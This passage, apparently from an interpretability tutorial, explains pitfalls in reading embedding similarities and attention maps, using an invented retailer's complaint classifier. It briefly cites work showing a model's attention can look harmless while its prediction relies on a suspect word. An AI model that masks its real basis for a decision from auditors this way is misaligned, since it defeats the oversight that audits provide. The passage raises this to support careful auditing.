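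Two remedies are common. Centring subtracts the average vector of a corpus from every embedding. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Suppose the first dimension averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the other two average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Centring turns the original pair into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which solves the problem. But it turns (15, 1, 0) and (15, 0, 1) into (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), whose similarity is still 0.96. Standardising turns them into (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the first dimension counts only as much as the others and the similarity is 0.5.

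Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrected similarities with people's ratings of word pairs. Standardising worked best and improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest dimensions also varied widely.

The correction doesn't always matter much. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found that Llama 2's similarities before and after standardising had a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.96 on three test sets, but 0.65 on a fourth. The retailer can easily compute the lists with and without standardising. Each model needs its own averages and standard deviations, calculated on the same messages, because fine-tuning may have moved the large dimensions.

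### Scales that training leaves open

Cosine values can also be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove this for a simple type of recommendation system in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Such a system gives each user and film a vector, and predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiply the first entry of every film vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 3. All the predictions stay the same, but the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. Dividing the film entries by 3 and multiplying the user entries by 3 gives −0.8 instead. If the training objective scores all these versions equally, the cosine similarity does not measure how alike the two films are. Steck and colleagues derive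 an extreme case in which every film is similar only to itself.

Whether the similarities are unique depends on how the system is trained. One common objective penalises large values in the product of the user and film vectors, which allows any rescaling of the vectors. Another penalises the two sets of vectors separately and gives unique similarities. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

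Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is the training, not the measure. If training keeps every film vector at length 1, the vectors can't be rescaled, because rescaling would change their lengths. Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because rescaling can preserve all the lengths when there are only a few films, but not in a large and varied collection. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected the directions.

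Many systems for comparing sentences train with vectors of length 1, but the middle layers of an ordinary classifier don't have this constraint. Standardising each dimension would undo a rescaling like the one in the film example, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor applied to the whole dimension. However, the remaining similarities still might not reflect meaning.

Frequency also affects the similarity values. In a regression on 2,710 observations, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the similarity between two uses of a word with the same meaning fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, a word about 1,000 times as common would score about 0.1 lower. This is another reason to choose control words that are about as frequent as "refund".

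### Phrases that are close to everything

Some items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. If every phrase in a collection gets a list of its ten nearest neighbours, a phrase appears in ten lists on average, but a hub may appear in hundreds or thousands.

Hubs arise because distances between vectors with many dimensions tend to be similar. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25, and none is below 20. With distances this similar, a point slightly nearer the centre of the data becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it isn't close to any of them.

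Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each, counting an item as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. With a measure that ranks neighbours exactly as cosine similarity does, they found between 2 and 213 hubs in each model's vocabulary. Half of Llama 3's 157 hubs each appeared in more than 1,400 of these lists of ten. Nearly all the top hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces and fragments of code. There were also hubs among passages of ordinary text, and these were mostly unrelated in meaning to the passages around them.

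Some odd neighbours may be hubs, which are texts that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. Cleaning the corpus reduces this risk. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) studied newsgroup posts, 268 of which were empty or contained only spaces. Ten of these were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts.

Nielsen and Hansen combined two corrections. The first makes the values in each dimension follow the same bell curve and scales all vectors to length 1. The second, mutual proximity, replaces the distance between two texts with the probability that each is the other's nearest neighbour, so a hub no longer counts as close to a text that is far away compared with the hub's distance to other texts. They tested the combination on four ready-made sentence-embedding models by classifying newsgroup posts according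 to their neighbours. A standard measure of hubs fell by 69 to 83 per cent, and errors fell by 7 to 9 per cent. Two other datasets had few hubs to begin with, and errors hardly changed. The first correction also reduces the influence of large dimensions, so fewer hubs may not be the only reason for the improvement.

A simpler check is enough for interpreting a list. The retailer can retrieve neighbours for a few hundred random phrases and count how often each result appears. If "worst company ever" is also near "weekend", "sofa" and "delivery slot", its presence near "refund" is weak evidence of a widened boundary. The retailer needs to repeat the count for each model, because training can create hubs. In one of the models that Nielsen and colleagues followed through training, passages of text had no hubs early on and hundreds later.

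### Lists that change from run to run

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give different neighbours. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random starting values. Only "metropolitan" and "national" were among the ten nearest neighbours of "international" in all three runs. "Ballet" ranked first in one run and second in another, but was missing from the top ten in the third.

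On average, two of the lists shared four words, a Jaccard overlap of 4/16, or 0.25. The hypothetical comparison of "refund" before and after fine-tuning had the same overlap. An overlap that suggests a large change in meaning can therefore occur even when the texts and the method stay the same.

Rare words had the least stable neighbours, but the neighbours of words that occurred 100 to 200 times were often unstable too. The order of the training texts also affected stability for word2vec. Lists of 100 neighbours showed about the same level of agreement as lists of ten. Wendlandt and colleagues also mention work by Antoniak and Mimno on how the choice of documents affects stability. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) cites both studies among several showing that neighbours vary significantly between training settings.

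These results are for word vectors trained from scratch on fairly small collections. Fine-tuning results should vary less because every run starts from the same base model, but the order of the examples and the starting values of the new classifier are still random. The retailer can measure this variation by fine-tuning three or more copies with different random seeds. If the copies' lists for "refund" overlap by 0.7 with one another but by only 0.25 with the base model's list, the change is probably real. If they overlap by only 0.3 with one another, an overlap of 0.25 with the base model's list is not evidence of drift.

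The reference corpus is also a sample, so some neighbours may depend on a few documents. Repeating the search on random halves of the messages shows which ones do. A phrase that appears near "refund" in nearly every half, and with every seed, is worth investigating.

### Words without a sentence

Models learn mostly from running text, so a word embedded by itself is an unusual input. The problem is particularly clear in GPT-2, where a single-token word is always in first position unless the user adds a start token. Timkey and van Schijndel found that almost all tokens in that position have similar representations. The word's neighbours may therefore be a poor guide to how the model represents it in the middle of a message.

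Averaging over many sentences avoids this, but it hides the differences between them. Ethayarajh measured how much of the variation in a word's vectors across sentences a single fixed vector could explain. After correction for the general similarity of all words, a fixed vector explained less than 5 per cent on average in every layer of the three models tested. Fixed vectors made from the contextual ones still did better than older word vectors on many standard tests, so they can usefully describe a word in general, though they describe its particular uses poorly.

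A word's vector represents its rare senses least well. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to recognise a word's categories from its vector, using words such as "apple", which Wikipedia uses for both a food and a company. With ordinary word vectors, the classifiers' success fell sharply for senses that made up less than about 30 per cent of a word's uses. When the researchers instead averaged separate sense vectors, weighted by frequency, the drop began at about 40 per cent. Giving every sense equal weight preserved the rare ones much better.

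An average over all occurrences of "refund" also weights senses by frequency. If 5 per cent of the messages containing the word concern tax refunds, that sense will hardly affect the average, and its neighbours may never appear in the list. The retailer can sort the occurrences by sense and retrieve separate lists for tax refunds and shop refunds.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also found that a vector can contain information that its neighbours don't reveal. When they increased the vectors from 100 to 400 dimensions, the score of a simple classifier rose from 0.723 to 0.747, but the score of a nearest-neighbour method fell from 0.738 to 0.727. The longer vectors had room for more peculiarities of each word, which made the neighbourhoods more mixed. So if a sense is missing from the list for "refund", that doesn't prove the model has lost it.

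Lists of neighbours can also put opposites together. Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and "My parcel arrived early" differs from "My parcel arrived late" in only one word. BERT's training has a similar effect, since it involves predicting missing words and either word would fit the gap. Fine-tuning gives the complaint classifier a reason to separate "early" from "late", because one of them signals a late delivery. It may have less reason to separate "refund approved" from "refund refused" if both usually come from customers who are still waiting for money. The model may still distinguish those two phrases when they appear as neighbours, because a small difference between vectors can be enough to change a label. Swapping one phrase for the other in a message would test whether it does.

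### Patterns that come from the corpus

The limits of a corpus can also make a false interpretation look convincing, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through a base BERT model and took the classification token's last-layer vector for each sentence. They then picked single entries of that vector, called neurons, and read the ten sentences from a collection that gave each neuron its highest values.

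For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who searched only one collection would have had a clear and apparently well-supported account of the neuron, but searching another would have contradicted it.

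Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

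Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why lists of neighbours can mislead. First, each collection of sentences covers a narrow part of the language, and BERT places the collections in largely separate regions. Second, nearby sentences in any region tend to be similar, so those furthest along a direction often share a topic even if the direction has no single meaning. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 in 25 sets.

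In 1.9 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, but in any one collection the figure was between 23 and 30 per cent, so most of the associations found in a single collection didn't hold in all four.

A list of neighbours has the same weakness as the experiment's rankings, which ordered sentences along a direction rather than by their distance from a term. If the retailer's reference messages all date from January, the neighbours of "refund" may be mostly about Christmas presents, whatever the model has learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, so the retailer could also use messages from another season, product reviews and a forum about tax. It would also help to mix in lists for random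 phrases and have someone read them all without knowing which is which.

### Changes that a high similarity hides

The opposite error is to conclude from a high similarity that nothing has changed. Chopra's comparison of activations and features, mentioned earlier, shows that a high similarity can hide large changes. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The same token's activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers tested.

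Chopra then compared the features that the sparse autoencoder found in these activations. Only a few features are active for each token, and each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. After training on logical inference, the similarity of the features was 0.874 in layer 7 of 26 but only 0.557 in layer 22.

A similarity of 0.96 is less reassuring than it sounds. For two vectors of length 1,

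$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(u, v))$$

so the difference between them is √0.08, or 28 per cent of the length of either. If a few large dimensions stay the same, most of that difference may lie in the smaller ones, which could matter more to the model's output. The average similarity of unrelated tokens in the same layer would also help to show whether 0.96 is high.

On the other hand, the feature scores may exaggerate the change. A feature is zero until its signal passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop from 1.02 to 0.98 switches the feature off, although the activation has barely moved. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one poorly.

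To see which features fine-tuning had switched on or off, Chopra found the main directions in which it had moved the activations, nudged the original model's activations along them, and recorded which features flipped. Some had no obvious connection with the task. For logical inference, 40 per cent of the classified features in layer 22 concerned computer code. That is only four features, because Chopra classified the ten that flipped most often for each selected direction, and there was only one such direction here. These features flipped in the nudged original model, so they may not flip in the fine-tuned one.

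The study therefore gives good evidence that high cosine similarity can hide changes, but weaker evidence about what those changes are. Even if "refund" has a similarity of 0.97 with its old vector, the classifier may treat the word differently.

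## Do attention weights explain a model's decision?

Suppose the complaint classifier labels the message about the broken desk "refund owed", and its attention map shows a heavy weight on "refund". Many researchers would infer that the word led to the label, but others deny that attention weights justify this inference.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against treating attention weights as explanations by testing two expectations. If the weights show which words are responsible for a decision, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance. A very different set of weights also shouldn't lead to the same decision, because then either set would explain it equally well. The paper found that neither expectation held consistently.

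### The models in the first experiments

Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, as it goes. Theirs was a BiLSTM, which reads in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can contain information from every other word. A single attention layer then combined the hidden states, and a final layer turned the result into a prediction:

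$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at word *t*, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ holds the final layer's parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. This is a favourable setting for reading attention as an explanation because each text has only one set of weights and the prediction depends directly on the weighted sum.

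The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, finding drug side effects in tweets and recognising illnesses from hospital records. The models also answered questions about short texts and decided whether one sentence followed from another.

### Do the weights agree with other measures?

For each text, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how far the prediction moves. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is

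$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* counts the pairs of words that both measures put in the same order and *D* counts the pairs that they put in opposite orders. Suppose attention ranks the words of a message "refund", "want", "I", "a", while leave-one-out ranks them "want", "refund", "I", "a". Five of the six pairs agree, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. A τ of 0.4 means that 70 per cent of pairs agree, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

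The table gives average correlations for some of the tasks. Where there are ranges, they cover the different labels.

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simple model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment, full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
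| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the simple model, the vector at each position depends only on the word there. Its attention weights agreed much better with the gradients than the BiLSTM's did, so the attention layer itself is probably not the main problem. The BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer is applied, so a heavy weight on the position of "refund" may reflect information from elsewhere in the message.

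Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words could lower the correlations, since a long text contains many of them and their order in a ranking means little. But these words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on nearly every task those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Attention may still rank the few most important words well and the rest badly.

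Later work by Neely and colleagues, described in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), raises a more basic doubt about the first premise. They found little correlation among a range of importance measures. They argue that disagreement with another measure counts against attention only if that measure is nearly ideal, and nobody has shown that any of these measures is.

### Can different weights lead to the same decision?

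To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace first kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had started with a large weight. In one film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, indicating a very negative review. Shuffling the weights typically changed that score by only 0.006.

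For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. Many texts in every dataset had such alternatives, some nearly as different from the original weights as the measure allows.

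The formula for the BiLSTM shows how this can happen. The final layer gives each hidden state a score, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Here are made-up scores for "I want a refund":

| Word | Score of its hidden state | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "want" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "a" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
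| "refund" | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Both sets of weights give an average of 2.6, so the prediction is the same, even though one map puts the most weight on "refund" and the other on "want". The hidden state at "want" can score as high as the one at "refund" because the network uses both words to compute each state.

The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these patients' records are clear evidence on their own. If so, attention is more informative when the evidence is concentrated in a few words, as it might be for a classifier that relies on the single word "refund".

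### The reply: weights belong to a network

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion drawn from alternative weights, for two reasons.

One objection is that the network computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, one text at a time, so they never showed that any trained network would produce the alternatives. They admit that those weights might be very unlikely under the original attention layer.

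A decision can have more than one valid explanation. A customer may write both "I want a refund" and "give me my money back", and either phrase would be enough for the label. Someone who points to the first phrase isn't wrong just because the second would also have been enough. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and the model reduces them to one number, so it would be surprising if only one set of attention weights could produce that number.

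Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the tasks needed attention in the first place. They trained versions of the models that had to give every word the same weight, and compared F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Learned attention | Even attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia, acute or chronic | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
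| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made almost no difference on the last two tasks, so both were dropped from the later tests. If a task doesn't need attention, shuffling the weights should do little harm. This baseline seems well worth running for any model whose attention people want to interpret. However, showing that a second network can manage without learned weights doesn't prove that the first network ignores its own.

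The choice of task matters in this dispute, and most of the early evidence came from classification. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites Vashishth and colleagues, who found that uniform attention weights made machine translation substantially worse, while random weights barely affected text classification.

Training also varies by chance, so Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated it with eight random seeds. The weights stayed much the same on SST but varied a good deal on hospital records of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising.

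### A whole model with different attention

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This is harder than finding new weights for one text, because the same parameters have to work for every text. On all four remaining tasks, they still found a model with about the same F1 as the original and clearly different attention, although the weights were harder to change than in the text-by-text search.

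They then tested whether the new weights were as useful as the old ones. They took a small classifier that processes each word separately and fixed each word's weight in advance, using weights from another source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
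| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small classifier performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it performed much worse with the imitating model's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training carry real information about which words matter.

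That seems right, but the dispute is about whether the weights show what the BiLSTM relied on for a particular text. Weights can pick out words that are useful for a task in general without showing this. The weights may also carry extra information into the small classifier, because the BiLSTM computed them after reading the whole text. The diabetes comparison is not quite fair, because the imitating model was itself worse, with an F1 of only 0.690 at the setting used there.

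The imitating models' unusual attention may still explain their decisions accurately. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such a model moves information to different hidden states during training, so its attention could correctly show where that information is. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) found some support for this. In a similar test, even the manipulated weights still tracked the hidden states that were most informative about the output.

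This weakens the second premise. Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, and then their attention should differ. The premise depends on something like the first assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Few people would defend that assumption for networks of this size.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also concede that researchers who want one true and faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs should hesitate to look for it in attention weights, because different weights can accompany the same predictions.

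### Removing what the model attends to most

Neither side had yet tested the obvious prediction that removing a heavily attended item should change the decision. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested it on topic classification and review-rating prediction, with five or ten possible labels. They asked only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that reach the attention layer, which is a weaker requirement than Jain and Wallace's, that attention identify the important words.

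Serrano and Smith's main model combines the words of each sentence, then attends to the sentences. They set the weight of the most attended sentence to zero, scaled up the other weights so that the total was again 1, and checked whether the label changed. They did the same for a random sentence.

The most attended sentence usually had a larger effect on the output probabilities than the random one. On questions from Yahoo Answers, removing it alone changed the label in 8.7 per cent of cases, while removing the random one alone did so in 1.3 per cent, so attention was informative. But across the four datasets, removing the most attended sentence left the label unchanged about 86 to 91 per cent of the time, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Part of the reason must be repetition, since a model can lose one of three sentences that mention football and still answer "sports".

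To allow for repetition, they removed items one by one until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. They ranked items by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. Attention usually did better than the random order but often much worse than the gradient. In every model with an encoder (a part that mixes information between words or sentences before the attention layer), the gradient needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Some models changed their label only after losing most of the items, including hundreds with tiny weights.

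Without an encoder, far fewer removals were enough, and attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's simple model and is probably the most useful result of the early dispute. Attention weights are a fair guide to the vectors they multiply, but a poor guide to the words once earlier layers have mixed those vectors.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and not a fail-safe one. Their method also changes weights by hand, so it is open to Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection. But the objection is weaker here because Serrano and Smith were testing a direct prediction about the original weights, not offering new ones as a rival explanation.

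### Why use attention at all?

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers used attention weights as explanations when input attribution methods already existed, a simpler question that they thought the dispute had missed. Most researchers wanted to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their intended audience was the model's developers, who care more about whether an explanation is faithful than whether it is convincing. Input attribution methods are designed to estimate each word's effect on the output. They typically follow the whole computation from input to prediction, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle. Researchers had even been judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly.

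The usual defence of treating attention weights as explanations is convenience, but Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who showed that a model's attention can look harmless while its prediction still depends on a suspect word. This is especially relevant to a retailer auditing someone else's classifier.

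I would put their conclusion slightly less strongly, because attribution methods have faults too.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of these methods are unreliable, and that deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. They also accept that attention may suit other users and goals, and that its role inside a model is worth studying for its own sake. Their point still applies to the retailer's question about the desk, because that is a developer's question about one prediction.

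### What carries over to transformers?

The early results came from networks with one attention layer just below the output, whereas transformers have many layers and heads. Parts of the argument apply even more strongly to transformers, but others need new evidence before they apply.

The problem of mixed vectors also affects transformers, because every layer mixes information between positions. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each internal vector was spread over the input words in both BiLSTM and transformer classifiers. On their scale, 0 means that one word has all the influence and 1 means that all words have equal influence. The transformers averaged 0.76 on IMDB, 0.73 on SST and 0.48 on the hockey and baseball posts. In both designs, attention agreed better with the importance of the internal vectors than with the importance of the input words.

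Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that this undermines the usual reading of attention maps, which assumes that a position in a deep layer still represents the word printed beside it. They report that the vectors in the middle layers were much less similar to the original word embeddings. When they shuffled the embeddings or added noise to the attention scores, the maps still looked linguistically sensible. They give no figures for either finding, and a vector can change a lot and still identify its word. The second finding is still a useful warning, because the model's understanding of the text can't be what makes a map look sensible after such damage.

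The experiments with alternative weights apply less directly to transformers. In the BiLSTM, the weights feed a single average, and swapping two of them can leave it unchanged. In a transformer, changing one head's weights alters the input to every later layer, but other heads may supply the same information, so only an experiment can show which effect is larger. In an early test, Kovaleva and colleagues made BERT's heads spread their attention evenly, and for many heads the change did no harm.

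The type of attention may also matter. Wen and colleagues found that additive attention, which is common in recurrent networks, tracked informative hidden states better than scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use. But their classification models used a simplified version without queries, so the finding is only indirect evidence about transformers.

One response is to follow attention through all the layers instead of reading a single map. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Abnar and Zuidema did this by treating the layers as a network of pipes, and their results agreed better with gradients and deletion tests than raw attention did. The survey adds that methods combining attention with gradients generally outperform attention alone.

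### Evidence from newer decoder models

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found a way to make attention useful in models that generate text. They start by observing that attention heads differ. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the article that also appeared in its answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated parts.

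Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient that says how far to trust it:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer $\ell$ gives to a passage *s* while the model writes its answer. To learn the coefficients, the researchers delete random parts of many example texts and record how the probability of the answer changes. They can then estimate influence in a new text without deleting anything.

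Suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.45 and 0.55, which ranks the second sentence higher. If the heads are instead weighted by coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimates are 0.73 and 0.27, and the first sentence ranks higher.

AT2 matched methods that need many deletions for every text while using a fraction of the computation, even where plain averages of attention weights were quite inaccurate. So the attention weights of these models contain information about what influences an answer. But the maker of a model can't tell which heads are reliable just by looking at the weights, and has to find out by changing the input.

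Two studies from 2026 tested whether more attention goes with more influence. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) pushed four models to attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help models keep track of context. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve. OPT-1.3B improved slightly over short distances and got slightly worse over longer ones. A larger Llama model got worse, though in only two runs.

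The result is weak evidence against the idea that attention to a token is what makes it useful. The increase was only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only for tokens five positions away. They also pushed every head in the same direction, which no trained model would do.

They also argue, even less convincingly, that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92 per cent in GPT-2, 90 per cent in the smaller Llama model and 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B. The models ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 10, 58.5 and 84 per cent of trials respectively. The model that kept the most attention did best, as one would expect if attention did matter. But the three models also differ in size and design, so these results can't settle the question.

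*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context, in 36 matched cases. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and two others received more attention. The sample is small, and attention was averaged over all the heads in one layer, a kind of average that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found unreliable.

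### Routing and reasons

Much of the dispute comes from using "attention" for two different claims. The first is about how much of each position's vector a head passes on to another position. Nobody disputes that attention weights record this, since they are part of the computation. The second is that part of the input was a reason for the output, meaning the output would have been different without it.

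Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate the effect of words' content from the effect of attention when they test explanations of Llama and Mistral models. In one version of their test, they remove information from some words but hold the attention weights at their original values, so any change in the output comes mainly from the lost content. In the other version, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text, so the change also includes the effect of the new attention weights. If the retailer removes "refund" from the desk message, the classifier may shift its attention to "broken leg", and the original attention map can't show that shift.

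The two sides are now closer than their papers' titles suggest. The early critics found that attention carries some information about importance, especially where little mixing has occurred. Recent defenders no longer treat the weights as an explanation by themselves. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, say that attention weights don't directly determine a model's output. They multiply the weights by gradients and divide the credit among the words, and they warn that the result is only as faithful as this approximation of the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that attention maps are good for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening in the model.

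What remains in dispute is mostly how much a map is worth before anyone has run such a test. For the desk message, the answer depends on which claim the retailer wants to make:

| Claim about the desk message | Does a heavy weight on "refund" support it? |
|---|---|
| The head gave the position of "refund" a large share of its attention | Yes, this is what the weight records |
| That position supplied much of the head's output | Only partly, because the output also depends on the value vectors |
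| The head was using the word "refund" | Weakly in the higher layers, where the vector also contains information from other words |
| The classifier chose "refund owed" because of the word "refund" | Not by itself, but it is a good reason to change the word and see whether the label changes |

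## Why can a token receive much attention and contribute little?

An attention head adds up value vectors, each scaled by its attention weight. A token with a large weight but a short value vector therefore adds little to the output, and value vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel.

Suppose the three tokens in the earlier "the refund" example have the value vectors below. Real value vectors often have 64 or more entries, and the model multiplies them by another matrix before using them, but two entries are enough to show the effect.

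| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight times value vector | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.70 | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.14, 0.07) | 0.16 |
| "the" | 0.10 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.07 |
| "refund" | 0.20 | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 |

The products add up to (0.31, 0.12), which is the head's output. "Refund" has less than a third of the start token's weight, but its product is more than twice as long.

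### Measuring the length of what a token adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. They tried this on a base BERT model with 992 Wikipedia passages.

BERT often gives special tokens and punctuation heavy attention weights, but these tokens contributed little. The heavier the weight on a separator token, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was weaker for the classification token (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25), and almost absent for other tokens (−0.06). This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add.

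Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the contribution of words like "the" mainly through their short value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

### Contribution weights

Length ignores direction. In the example, the start token's product has a length of 0.16, but it points largely away from the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone take this into account in *Contribution Weights*, which defines the contribution of token *j* to the output at position *i* as

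$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

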